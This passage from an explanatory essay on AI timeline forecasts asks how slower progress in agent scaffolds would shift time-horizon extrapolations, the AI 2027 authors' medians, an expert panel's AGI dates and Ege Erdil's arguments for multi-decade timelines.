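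In a simple extrapolation, a plateau in scaffolds would add less than a year to the time models take to reach an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The early Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, so reaching 2,000 would take 9.3 doublings. At 4 months per doubling, that is just over three years. If a plateau made each doubling take 1.26 times as long, as in the example above, it would be almost four. Both estimates leave out any speed-up from AI doing AI research, which would shorten them.

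The group's best-known date was never quite its median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an August podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, his median had moved later, though the whole team still saw the date as one of the most likely years. The most likely year can come well before the median if the distribution has a long late tail, and a higher chance of needing a discovery makes that tail longer.

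The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has much longer timelines. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 for AGI and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, AI must do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That depends on complete working systems, so each answer already includes a guess about scaffolds, but the medians don't show how much that guess affected the dates. Someone who adds years to 2050 for slow scaffolds may be counting the same delay twice.

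Ege Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines, which he made for Epoch AI in 2025, hardly depends on scaffolds. His median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within 10. He started from Nvidia's revenue, since Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on. If that revenue kept growing at its past rate, it would take seven or eight years to match the value of all remote work, which he put at about $20 trillion a year. He expected growth to slow long before then, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

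Erdil also doubted that AI could speed up its own development dramatically through software alone. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power and data. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months in the following decade without much growth in computing power.

His third reason is more closely related to scaffolding. He expected AI to lose much of its advantage in speed and cost as it moved from short answers to long jobs with many steps. He also thought that automating all remote work would take at least as much computation as the brains of the people who do it now. Scaffolds can increase or reduce the loss of advantage. LATS multiplied the number of model calls by at least 80, while the best specialist scaffolds cut costs sharply.

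Excellent scaffolds next year would therefore move Erdil's median only a little, mainly by making agents cheaper to run. He would still expect revenue growth to slow and experiments to limit research. Kokotajlo's forecast is more sensitive to scaffolds because it extends a trend in what agents can do, so a change in that trend's slope would change his date.
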